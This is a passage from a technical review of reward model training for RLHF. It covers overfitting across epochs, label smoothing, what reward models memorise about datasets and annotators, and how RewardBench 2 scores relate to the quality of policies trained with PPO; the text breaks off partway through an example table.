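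There are two likely reasons why reward models tolerate repetition less well. First, a demonstration gives the model a target for every token, whereas a comparison gives it only one yes-or-no label for two whole responses, which is easy to memorise. Second, a policy with overconfident probabilities can still write good text, but a reward model is useful only if its scores are right for text it wasn't trained on.

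### What one gradient step does with rare evidence

Zhu and colleagues trace the overfitting to options that appear in very few comparisons. They simplify the problem to a multi-armed bandit, a list of K options with fixed true scores, so the reward model is a table with one number per option.

Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which is the same as fully minimising the log-loss. It gives an unbounded score to an option that was tried once and won, as in the earlier three-option example.

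Zhu and colleagues prove that such accidents are fairly common in some datasets. For any number of comparisons n above 500, they construct a bandit in which each comparison has a 1/n chance of including a rare, worse option. This option has at least a 36% chance of appearing exactly once, and if it does, at least a 26% chance of beating the better option. So at least 9% of the time (36% × 26%), the fitted model has an unboundedly high loss on new comparisons, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring option chooses the worse one. With twenty such options, each with an independent 9% chance of causing this error, at least one causes it about 85% of the time.

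If the chance that each pair is compared stays fixed as the dataset grows, maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true scores. The problem arises when some options stay rare no matter how much data is collected. This is plausible for language because new prompts keep introducing new topics and formats.

Stopping early helps because, as described earlier, one gradient step from equal scores ranks options by their wins minus their losses. In symbols,

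r(a) − r(b) = α × [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b)],

where α is the step size, with constant factors left out. An option with one win from one trial gets +1. An option with 60 wins and 40 losses gets +20, so the well-tested option ranks first. Maximum likelihood would reverse this order. If the 100 comparisons were all against the same opponent, it would put the well-tested option only log(60/40), or about 0.4, above that opponent, while the score of the option with one win would grow without limit.

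Wins minus losses can also favour an option just because it was tried more often. An option with 600 wins and 560 losses scores +40, twice as much as the option with 60 wins and 40 losses, though the first wins only 52% of the time.

A real epoch also consists of hundreds of small steps rather than one large one. While the margins are close to zero, the factor 1 − σ(m) stays near 0.5 for every comparison, so the small steps add up to roughly one large step. The margins grow later in the epoch, so the theorem describes the beginning of training better than the end of the first pass.

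### Replacing labels with the model's own predictions

Zhu and colleagues wanted a method that keeps learning about well-tested options without trusting rare comparisons too much. Their algorithm, iterative data smoothing, starts with ordinary labels, where y = 1 means that the labeller preferred the first response. It then repeats two steps:

1. Train the reward model on the current labels.
2. Move each label towards the model's prediction: new y = (1 − β) × old y + β × σ(m).

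Labels between 0 and 1 are called soft labels. With a soft label y, the loss is −y log σ(m) − (1 − y) log σ(−m), which is lowest when the margin m is log(y/(1 − y)), so training no longer pushes the margin to grow forever. The table shows the calculation for one update with β = 0.7, the value in their language model experiments.

| Margin after the first epoch | Predicted probability | New label | Best margin for the new label |
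|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.49 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the model's prediction differs from the labeller's choice, and the label has become almost a tie. This change is useful if the labeller made a mistake, but it removes a needed correction if the model is wrong.

In the bandit, the method works because scores and labels change at different speeds. When two options are compared often, their scores move apart quickly and reach about the right difference while the labels are still close to 1. When two options are compared only once, their scores barely move, so the model keeps predicting about 50% and the label drifts towards 0.5, which corresponds to equal scores. The step sizes must make the labels change more slowly than the scores of common pairs but faster than those of rare ones.

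The method still has to stop at the right time, because Zhu and colleagues prove that if it runs until nothing changes, every label ends at 0.5 and every option has the same score. They also tried a version that keeps the original labels but gives less weight to comparisons the model is unsure about. That version can end at the true scores, but in preliminary experiments it did worse and overfitted.

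The bandit experiment used 60 comparisons with 10 or 20 options. Ordinary training overfitted. So did a method that subtracts a penalty from the scores of options with few comparisons, probably because a finite penalty cannot correct an unbounded score. With smoothing, the loss fell and then levelled off, and the policy reached the best option. These results come from a single random run and depend heavily on which comparisons were sampled.

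The language model experiments used the reward models described earlier, with labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model. With smoothing, the loss kept falling after the point where ordinary training began to overfit. Ordinary training also noticeably reduced test accuracy on Anthropic's data, but hardly reduced it on OpenAI's summaries.

For each method, the team picked the reward model with the lowest validation loss and trained a 125-million-parameter policy against it, so ordinary training also had the benefit of early stopping. Policies trained against the ordinary reward models still began to overoptimise within a few thousand steps, while the gold score kept rising for policies trained with smoothing. The policies also differed clearly on the summaries, even though the reward models had similar loss and accuracy there. This is good evidence that smoothing helped in these experiments,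 and that reward models with small differences on held-out comparisons can produce policies with larger differences.

The steady fall in loss may come partly from returning to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which would limit any rise in loss even without smoothing. Zhu and colleagues found this helpful because one bad set of labels could damage the model.

Other work also supports soft labels, though not this algorithm. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes training on the comparisons with the strongest preferences. The training loss quickly fell to zero as the model learned surface patterns. Soft labels prevented this and significantly improved performance. These were the clearest comparisons in the dataset, so unlucky labels can't fully explain overfitting.

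Cohere used soft labels for *Command A*, including 0.999 for its most reliable comparisons and 0.5 for reliable ties. A label of 0.999 makes the best margin 6.9 instead of infinity. But Cohere also reported the second-epoch collapse mentioned earlier, so soft labels may not be enough to make repeating the data safe.

### From a table of scores to a neural network

In the bandit, learning about one option reveals nothing about an option that it was never compared with, even indirectly. A neural network shares features between responses, so a comparison can change the scores of many others. The effect is easy to calculate if only the last layer learns. Let h be the network's internal representation of a response, and let its score be the dot product of h with a list of weights. A training step of size η on one comparison changes the score of some other response z by

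η(1 − σ(m)) × [h(z)·h(preferred) − h(z)·h(other)].

The score of z rises if its representation is more similar to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. The bandit is the special case in which no two options have anything in common, so a comparison changes only the scores of the two options in it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives similar formulas for other kinds of reward model.

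The result about wins and losses also holds for this simple network, with features in place of options. If all weights start at zero, one step on the whole dataset gives each feature a weight proportional to its wins minus its losses, counted over the pairs where only one response has the feature. This difference is +1 for an unusual format that appears in one winning response, and +20 for a habit of answering the question directly that has 60 wins and 40 losses.

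Sharing features makes a single unlucky label less dangerous than in the bandit, because most of a response's score comes from features that also appear in many other comparisons. Memorising the score of one exact text also does little direct harm, since a policy will almost never write that text again. But developers normally train the whole network, which can learn to recognise individual responses. With enough passes over the data, it may behave more like the table, and the features it uses for memorising can affect its scores for new text.

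A different problem arises when a common feature is correlated with what people prefer but isn't the reason they prefer it. If longer responses win 60 of 100 comparisons because they tend to be more complete, length also gets +20 after one step. Smoothing doesn't correct this, because a model that has learned to prefer length will predict that longer responses win, which reinforces the labels that favor them.

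Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied random variation in the labels and that bias may contribute too. They say in their preprint that they "pinpoint the root cause" of overfitting and overoptimisation, but in the abstract of the 2024 conference version they mention only "potential reasons". The more modest wording fits the evidence better, because their gold model's labels contained random errors but none of the systematic ones that human labellers make.

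## What reward models memorise about datasets and annotators

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao explained overfitting as the result of rare options and unlucky labels, and tested the idea with a simulated judge. Comparisons from real people also reflect how the dataset was made, such as which chatbot wrote a response and who judged it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova measured what reward models memorise from two such datasets.

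### Measuring memorisation one comparison at a time

In both datasets, people chatted with language models and judged the responses. PRISM contains 57,900 comparisons from about 1,400 people. In the first turn of a conversation, each person saw up to four responses from a pool of 21 models and scored them from 1 to 100. In later turns, they compared two responses from the model they had scored highest in the first. The English part of Community Alignment contains 137,000 comparisons from about 770 people in India and the United States. Llama 3.3 70B generated all four responses at every turn, and the person picked the best one, which gives three comparisons per turn.

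The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta with about a billion parameters. The team froze the original weights and trained small added matrices, called low-rank adapters, which had 22.5 million parameters, about 2% of the total.

Counterfactual memorisation is how much better a model predicts an example when that example was in its training data than when it was not. For a comparison, it is

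memorisation = (average probability given to the person's choice by models that trained on the comparison) − (the same average for models that did not).

Suppose a user preferred a one-line answer to a five-paragraph one. Models trained on this comparison give the user's choice an average probability of 0.9, and models not trained on it give 0.4. Memorisation is the difference, 0.5, and the rest of the data led models to slightly favour the five-paragraph answer. If the two averages were 0.95 and 0.90, memorisation would be only 0.05, because the models could predict the choice from other comparisons. Averages of 0.20 and 0.15 also give 0.05, but here the models predict the choice poorly even after training on it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analysed both averages as well as the difference.

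To get the averages, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset. Each person's comparisons were all included in 20 of the subsets and all left out of the other five. Leaving them out together stops a model from learning a person's taste from their other comparisons, but the difference between the averages then reflects both what the models memorised about one comparison and what they learned about the person who made it. The team thinks this matters little, because memorisation varied much more among one person's comparisons than between people.

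The average covers only five models. If the predicted probability typically varies by 0.2 between models, the average will be off by about 0.09. The results are therefore more reliable for large groups of comparisons than for single ones.

The measure also counts inflated margins as memorisation. If training on a pair raises its score margin from 1 to 4, the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.98, so memorisation is 0.25 even though the model ranks the pair correctly both times.

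### Three epochs

The team trained the reward models for three epochs to study memorisation, although validation loss and accuracy were both best after one. Accuracy on unseen comparisons fell from 65% after one epoch to 63% after three on PRISM, and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The extra epochs therefore made the models rank more unseen pairs wrongly, as well as inflating the margins. OpenAI and Anthropic found that accuracy rose by one point with each doubling of the data. At that rate, losing two or three points cancels the benefit of four to eight times as much data.

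The training loss also dropped sharply at every epoch boundary. Every batch in the first epoch is new, so the training loss is in effect a loss on unseen comparisons. In the second epoch, the comparisons repeat. If the model had learned only general rules, such as that clear answers beat vague ones, the loss would keep declining gradually across the boundary, because one more training step barely changes a general rule. A sudden drop means that the model has retained something about the particular comparisons it was trained on. The drops continued when the team extended five of the PRISM runs to ten epochs.

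By the end of training, the models gave a high probability to most of the comparisons they had trained on. Models that had never trained on those comparisons also gave most of them a high probability. Few comparisons had a large gap between the two probabilities.

### What the memorised comparisons have in common

To find out which comparisons needed memorising, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features, including length, emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They used language models and other software to produce the features, and added the datasets' own information about users and responses. They trained a small network to predict the memorisation figures from these features. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment.

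The table shows how much each group of features contributed to the predictions, on average. Larger numbers mean more influence.

| Features | PRISM: trained on | PRISM: held out | PRISM: memorisation | Community: trained on | Community: held out | Community: memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | one model only | one model only | one model only |
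| Strength of the human preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Traits of the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

**Strong preferences.** In PRISM, preference strength is the gap between the user's two scores. Models trained on a comparison gave the user's choice a higher probability when the gap was larger. For models that had not trained on it, the gap made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation, because they think a good reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the subtle ones.

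Part of this pattern follows from the set-up. The PRISM loss included a term modelled on Llama 2's, which requires a larger score margin where the user's preference is stronger and so pushes trained models towards the reported result. The Community Alignment loss had no such term, but users in that dataset never gave scores, so the team estimated preference strength from cases where several people judged the same responses. If half chose A and half chose B, a model with one score per response can't fit both halves. The average probability it gives to people's choices is 0.5 however long it trains, so weak preferences will look poorly memorised.

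A reward model also probably shouldn't memorise close calls, because the label on a near-tie is close to random and memorising it teaches the model little about other responses. The weak effect on held-out comparisons is more worrying, because it suggests that the models could hardly tell a strong preference from a weak one in new data. Llama 2's reward model did much better at this, as described earlier. PRISM may be harder because people use its 1 to 100 scale differently, so a 20-point gap doesn't reflect the same strength of preference for everyone.

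On PRISM, the most influential group of features identified which model wrote the response. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to some of the 21 chatbots, presumably because they recognised those chatbots' styles. They did badly on held-out comparisons in which the user preferred a response from a lower-scoring chatbot. They did much better on such comparisons after training on them, so they had memorised the exceptions.

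Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as an artefact of how the dataset was built, but it is not entirely one. The reward models' ranking of the chatbots agreed closely with the users' own, and a chatbot that people usually prefer probably does write better answers. But recognising which chatbot wrote a response is of little use in RLHF, where the reward model has to compare responses from the same policy. Accuracy was lower when both responses in a PRISM comparison came from the same chatbot, even on comparisons in the training data. Accuracy on a mixture of chatbots can therefore overstate how well a reward model will guide a policy.

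**Length and compliance.** These features mattered about twice as much for held-out comparisons as for those in the training data. The reward models had learned that longer, more complex responses usually win, and so do responses that do what the user asked. They applied both rules to unseen comparisons, including ones where the user had preferred a short answer or a refusal. In training they could memorise these exceptions, but the memory didn't help with new ones. This is the situation in the example of the one-line answer above. (The length bias shrank with more data in the WorldPM experiment, described later.)

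A bias towards flattery seems less of a danger than a bias towards length. Held-out models did markedly worse when only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without challenge, whereas one would expect them to do better if they rewarded that habit by default.

To find features without listing them in advance, the team also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that finds a small set of recurring differences between responses, and had a language model describe each difference. On PRISM, comparisons that the models got right with or without training on them tended to have long, neutral, compliant winning responses. The most heavily memorised comparisons had brief winning responses, sometimes a single word. On Community Alignment, the groups were harder to tell apart, probably because one model wrote all the responses.

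Both analyses identify features that correlate with memorisation, but they do not establish what causes it. That would require changing the reward model's internal representations and observing the effect.

The models were small, but repeating the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and ten training runs produced the same top groups of features. The larger model memorised slightly more but did hardly any better on unseen comparisons. Models above 10 billion parameters could still behave differently. These models were also trained with low-rank adapters, which tend to memorise less than full training does, so fully trained reward models may memorise more.

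### Do reward models learn their annotators' quirks?

User traits had only a modest influence on memorisation in PRISM. In Community Alignment they were the second-largest influence, mostly because of people with no more than a secondary education. The reward models did much worse on this group's comparisons when they had not trained on those comparisons.

Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or topics discussed. But roughly nine in ten of its members came from a second recruitment wave that the dataset's creators organised to reach less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this user trait through the group's prompts and preferences. The data cannot separate the effects of education and recruitment wave because the two overlap so much.

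That conclusion has a further problem. The team held out individual people rather than whole waves, so each reward model still trained on about four-fifths of the second wave. If people in that wave shared a distinctive taste that the model could learn, it should have been able to predict the choices of the remaining fifth. It failed to, which suggests that it memorised individual comparisons from the second wave. That would happen if those people's choices were less consistent, or varied more from person to person.

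Language models can learn annotators' habits in tasks other than reward modelling. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets for testing language understanding. For one of them, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 multiple-choice questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. BERT, a language model from 2018, could often recognise that person's questions from the text. Telling BERT who had written each question raised its accuracy from 52% to 56%.

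Geva and colleagues then removed groups of five less prolific writers from the training data and tested BERT on the questions those writers had written. For all five groups they tried, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose about as often as it fell.

BERT could score low on a writer's questions simply because they are hard. To check this, researchers moved 10% to 30% of one prolific writer's questions into the training data, keeping its total size the same. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so BERT had lacked examples of the writer's habits. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI, where 380 people had written roughly 400,000 examples.

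The annotators in these datasets wrote the questions and answers, so the text contained their habits. Annotators for reward models mostly choose between two model-generated responses. Even when they write the prompt, it is the same for both responses, so recognising the annotator from it helps the reward model predict their choice only if it has also learned what that annotator prefers.

Several experiments have tested this by comparing accuracy on people who contributed to the training data with accuracy on people who did not. InstructGPT's reward model lost about three points on unfamiliar labellers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) included an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with 0.6 billion parameters as a baseline. It was tested on PRISM and on OpenAI's summary comparisons,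 with 100 or 150 training comparisons per person for the summaries.

| Data | Familiar people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| PRISM | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| Summaries, 100 per person | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Summaries, 150 per person | 61.5% | 60.4% |

The gaps of about one point on the summaries are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, and there is no gap on PRISM. InstructGPT's larger gap may reflect its small pool of contractors, which gives each person's tastes more influence on the reward model. Each contractor ranked responses to roughly 800 prompts on average, while PRISM has about 40 comparisons per person.

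Reward models have low accuracy on PRISM, and a larger model helps only somewhat. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on adjusting reward models to individual raters, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,113 PRISM users and tested it on 278 others. The model reached 64% accuracy, about three points more than a half-billion-parameter model.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for individual tastes in the same two datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues used. They kept an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model fixed and trained a new scoring layer on top of it, with one part shared by all users and another specific to each user.

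On Community Alignment, the new layer improved accuracy by 3.0 points for the users it had trained on. The shared part alone improved accuracy by 2.9 points for 60 new users. Switching off the user-specific part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Fitting that part to only five comparisons from a new user lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points, because the part fitted noise in those comparisons.

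The method can find individual preferences when they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the fixed reward model represents poorly. Lee and colleagues' personalised method scored about 1.7 points higher on PRISM than their ordinary reward model, though the two also differed in ways other than personalisation.

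Reward models therefore seem to learn little about individual annotators that carries over to new comparisons, though they can still memorise a great deal about them. Eldagla and colleagues also tested LoRe, an earlier method that gives each user a personal mix of several shared scoring rules. LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its training comparisons but only 61% on the test set, three points below the reward model it started from. With a single shared rule, which left little room to memorise, it did almost as well as that starting model.

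An error in LoRe's published code meant that a reward model could identify the preferred response by its lack of brackets. The code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected response reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. Held-out accuracy was about 98%, and fell to about 59% when Eldagla and colleagues corrected the format. The held-out comparisons had the same brackets, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or whole response models, because this kind of shortcut shows up only on test data from a different source.

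### Confident scores where annotators disagree

Annotators' individual tastes affect the labels, though reward models may learn little about those tastes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has four judgements for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody felt strongly.

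The team read samples of these disputes and sorted them by cause. Differences over preferred response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, played a part in only 14% and 24% respectively. Most disagreement therefore came from differences in taste or from unclear prompts, and more careful annotators would not remove it.

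Developers often reduce several judgements to a majority vote before training. If three of four annotators prefer the longer response, the majority label shows only that it won. The score margin that best fits all four labels is log(3/1), or about 1.1, which gives the longer response a 75% chance of being preferred, whereas the best fit to the majority label alone is an infinite margin. Most datasets have only one judgement per pair, which hides disagreement in the same way.

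Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on both datasets and compared their scores on agreed and disputed pairs. One model, trained to predict ratings from 1 to 5, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner. The average gap was 1.22 points for disputed pairs and 0.86 when annotators agreed on a tie, so the gap for disputed pairs was slightly closer to that for clear wins than to that for ties.

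They also tested whether a small score margin could identify the pairs with strong preferences on both sides. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing would give 0.5. Bradley–Terry reward models got 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Pairs that annotators agreed were tied may have lowered these figures, because they also have small margins.

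Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote made the models less confident about all pairs but no better at finding the disputed ones. A single score per response cannot distinguish two equally good responses from two that divide opinion. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict both an average score and a spread for each response. This model identified disputed pairs better (0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2) and predicted preferences just as accurately.

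## Two passes over the data: the RewardBench 2 reward models and the policies they trained

Most of the evidence so far favours a single epoch. OpenAI saw InstructGPT's validation loss worsen with more than one epoch, and in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* accuracy was lower after three epochs than after one. However, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *REWARDBENCH 2* that a second epoch can help. They built a new test for reward models, trained 120 reward models to see which settings raised scores on it, and used 17 of them to train policies. The policies show whether a few points of accuracy on the test make any difference when a reward model is used for training.

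### One right answer among four

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model scores four responses and earns a point only if the one correct response gets the highest score. Random guessing would get 25% of these prompts right. Picking the best of four responses is harder than picking the better of two. If its errors were independent, a reward model that scores the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time would get 73% of the prompts right (0.9³).

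The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", which are questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For ties, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The final score is the unweighted average of the scores across the six domains.

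RewardBench 2 labels a response correct on the basis of more than someone's preference. For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on the label. A program checked whether responses followed precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, and the researchers checked every maths and safety item by hand. Differences in taste should therefore limit scores less than they do on ordinary held-out comparisons.

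The reward models were trained on the usual comparison labels, though most came from a language model instead of people. The two datasets were the Tulu mix, with 270,000 comparisons judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix, with 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets. Most of the reward models started from versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters.

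### Changing only the number of epochs

Malik and colleagues report that eight of their eighteen best reward models trained for two epochs. Each of the eighteen is the top scorer for one combination of starting model and training data, so their other settings differ too. If the number of epochs made no difference and the team had tried one and two epochs equally often, about nine would have trained for two epochs by chance. The count suggests that a second epoch is usually harmless, but it is not evidence of a benefit.

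An appendix has better evidence, from runs that differ only in the number of epochs. The table gives their average scores.

| Starting model | Data | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁶) | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 1 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 3 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 20 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 3 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
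| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tulu | 3 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

The second epoch raised the score in four of the five settings, and the third never improved on the second. Some of these differences could be due to chance. Two of the reward models in the policy experiments were trained for one epoch from the same starting model, with the same data and learning rate, yet they scored 60.0 and 59.1. The gains of 0.3 and 1.1 points are therefore weak evidence, but the gains of 2.9 and 3.5 are probably real. The drop at the highest learning rate, where three epochs lowered the score by 5.8 points, is probably real too.

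In the first three rows of the table, the scores rise and then fall as the product of the learning rate and the number of epochs increases. This product is a rough measure of how much training a model has had. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern.

| Learning rate × epochs (× 10⁻⁶) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 (two runs) | 63.5 | 61.9 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

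Three epochs at the lowest learning rate gave the same score as one epoch at three times that rate. This suggests the second epoch helped because one epoch of such small steps left the models undertrained. A single epoch at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ might have done as well, but the team tried no rates between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. The pattern also comes from only nine runs with one starting model and one dataset.

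### Why the results on epochs conflict

*A Long Way to Go* is the other main source of evidence that repetition can be harmless. Its reward models, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama, trained on three datasets:

- 18,000 human comparisons of answers to general questions (WebGPT)
- 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers, labelled by upvotes
- 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, in which a language model had been told to write one good reply and one bad one (RLCD)

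The researchers give no figures for the five-epoch runs mentioned earlier, in which accuracy did not fall significantly. The WebGPT evaluation set has 1,600 pairs, so accuracy measured on it is uncertain by about 2.4 points either way, and a drop like the one in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* could go unnoticed. Such a drop would be easier to see on the 10,000 Stack Exchange evaluation pairs.

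Repeating the data may have caused only a small drop because the models apparently memorised little of it. In the five-epoch runs, the researchers averaged each training pair's score margin over the second to fifth epochs, and most of the averages were close to zero. A reward model that had memorised its training data would have large positive margins on nearly all of it.

The learning rate has the most direct support as an explanation for the conflicting results, because Malik and colleagues varied it while holding other settings fixed. It might also help explain the collapse that Cohere saw in a second epoch. The first stage of training for *Command A* used a peak learning rate of 40 × 10⁻⁶, twice the highest rate in the table, although its large batches may have made such a high rate safer. Cohere avoided repetition by training once on about 4 million lower-quality samples before a second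 stage with a much lower learning rate.

Other developers still follow the one-epoch rule at low learning rates. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on combining human feedback with checkable rewards, tried learning rates of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁶ but trained for only one epoch, because Bradley–Terry models are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch". Malik and colleagues got their clearest gains from a second epoch at rates in this range.

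The data also matter. Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for both datasets, but accuracy fell noticeably only on Anthropic's comparisons. Their experiment doesn't show which property of the data caused the difference.

Dataset size is one possible explanation, but these papers didn't vary it together with the number of epochs. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, a second epoch at the same learning rate added 3.5 points with the 270,000 Tulu comparisons and 1.1 points with the 80,000 Skywork comparisons. The two datasets also have different prompts and labels, so the difference in gains may not be due to size at all.

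Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. OpenAI reported that the loss got worse, whereas RewardBench 2 depends only on the order and relative spacing of the reward model's scores. Doubling every margin would leave its results unchanged, even for ties. But this can't be the whole explanation, because extra epochs reduced accuracy in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* and on Anthropic's data.

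Overfitting that would lower accuracy on held-out comparisons may also not show up on a new benchmark. A second epoch could make a reward model worse at predicting GPT-4o's choices on unseen Tulu comparisons while making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Memorised labelling errors would probably first affect comparisons between responses of similar quality, and RewardBench 2 has few of those. Malik and colleagues don't report accuracy on held-out comparisons from their training data, so this explanation is untested.

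### From benchmark score to better answers

To test the reward models with best-of-N, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B write 16 responses to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87, so the benchmark accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in that quality. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

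The team trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The policy again started as the version of Tulu 3 8B fine-tuned on demonstrations, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The table groups the 17 reward models. Its best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tasks, so only figures within a column are comparable.

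| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a Tulu model, trained on data that include the Tulu mix | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| From a Tulu model, with labels flipped on purpose | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| From a Tulu model, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

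The reward models in the top row spanned nineteen points on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them with PPO performed almost equally well. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6, and the lowest-scoring reward model, at 49.8, produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one.

Extra epochs had equally little effect on these policies. In one pair of otherwise identical reward models, a second epoch raised the benchmark score from 64.8 to 68.7, while the PPO result went from 59.9 to 59.8. At the highest learning rate, training for three epochs instead of one lowered the benchmark score by 5.8 points and the best-of-16 result by 3.5, but the PPO result by only 0.5.

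There are limits to what these flat scores show. The team reported the best checkpoint from each PPO setting, so if a policy soon learned to exploit its reward model, the reported score still reflects the quality it reached before that. The KL penalty also kept the policy near its starting point. The data may have limited the scores too, because training the policy directly on the Tulu comparisons, with no separate reward model, gave a similar score of 60.3.

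Of the 17 reward models, those trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results but barely improved the policy in PPO. Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 8B descend from the same pretrained model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the poor PPO results. A weaker KL penalty didn't fix this. Reward models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, also did worse than the top group. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished one.

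*A Long Way to Go* reports a case where reward model accuracy fell but policy quality rose. The researchers removed Stack Exchange comparisons until longer answers no longer won more often than shorter ones. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but a simulated judge preferred the resulting policy's answers to the ordinary PPO policy's 57% of the time, and the new policy's answers were about 40% shorter. On RLCD, the same filtering lowered both accuracy and policy quality.

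The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses close to a target length. The judge preferred the resulting policies to the starting ones 56% to 64% of the time, almost exactly as often as it preferred policies trained with real reward models. The judge may favour long answers, but picking the longest of eight responses usually did worse, so length alone doesn't explain its preferences. The real reward models therefore added little to PPO beyond what the length formula provided, even though they had picked the better response 62% to 80% of the time.

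*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained policies from Tulu 3 8B with 17 reward models. The reward models' scores on a test of cultural awareness explained over 60% of the variation in policy quality, while their scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. A benchmark may be a better predictor when it tests what researchers later measure in the policy.

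*R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of producing only a number. The two scored similarly on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Training with one steadily improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, while training with the other made the policy's performance collapse, even though the reward kept rising in both runs.

### When identical rankings give different training signals

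*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy can fail to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy also learns from the distances between them. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from, however accurate the order is.

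Suppose a policy answers a prompt with response A, B or C, each about a third of the time, and almost never with D. Two reward models, "wide" and "narrow", both rank the four responses correctly.

| Response | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 |
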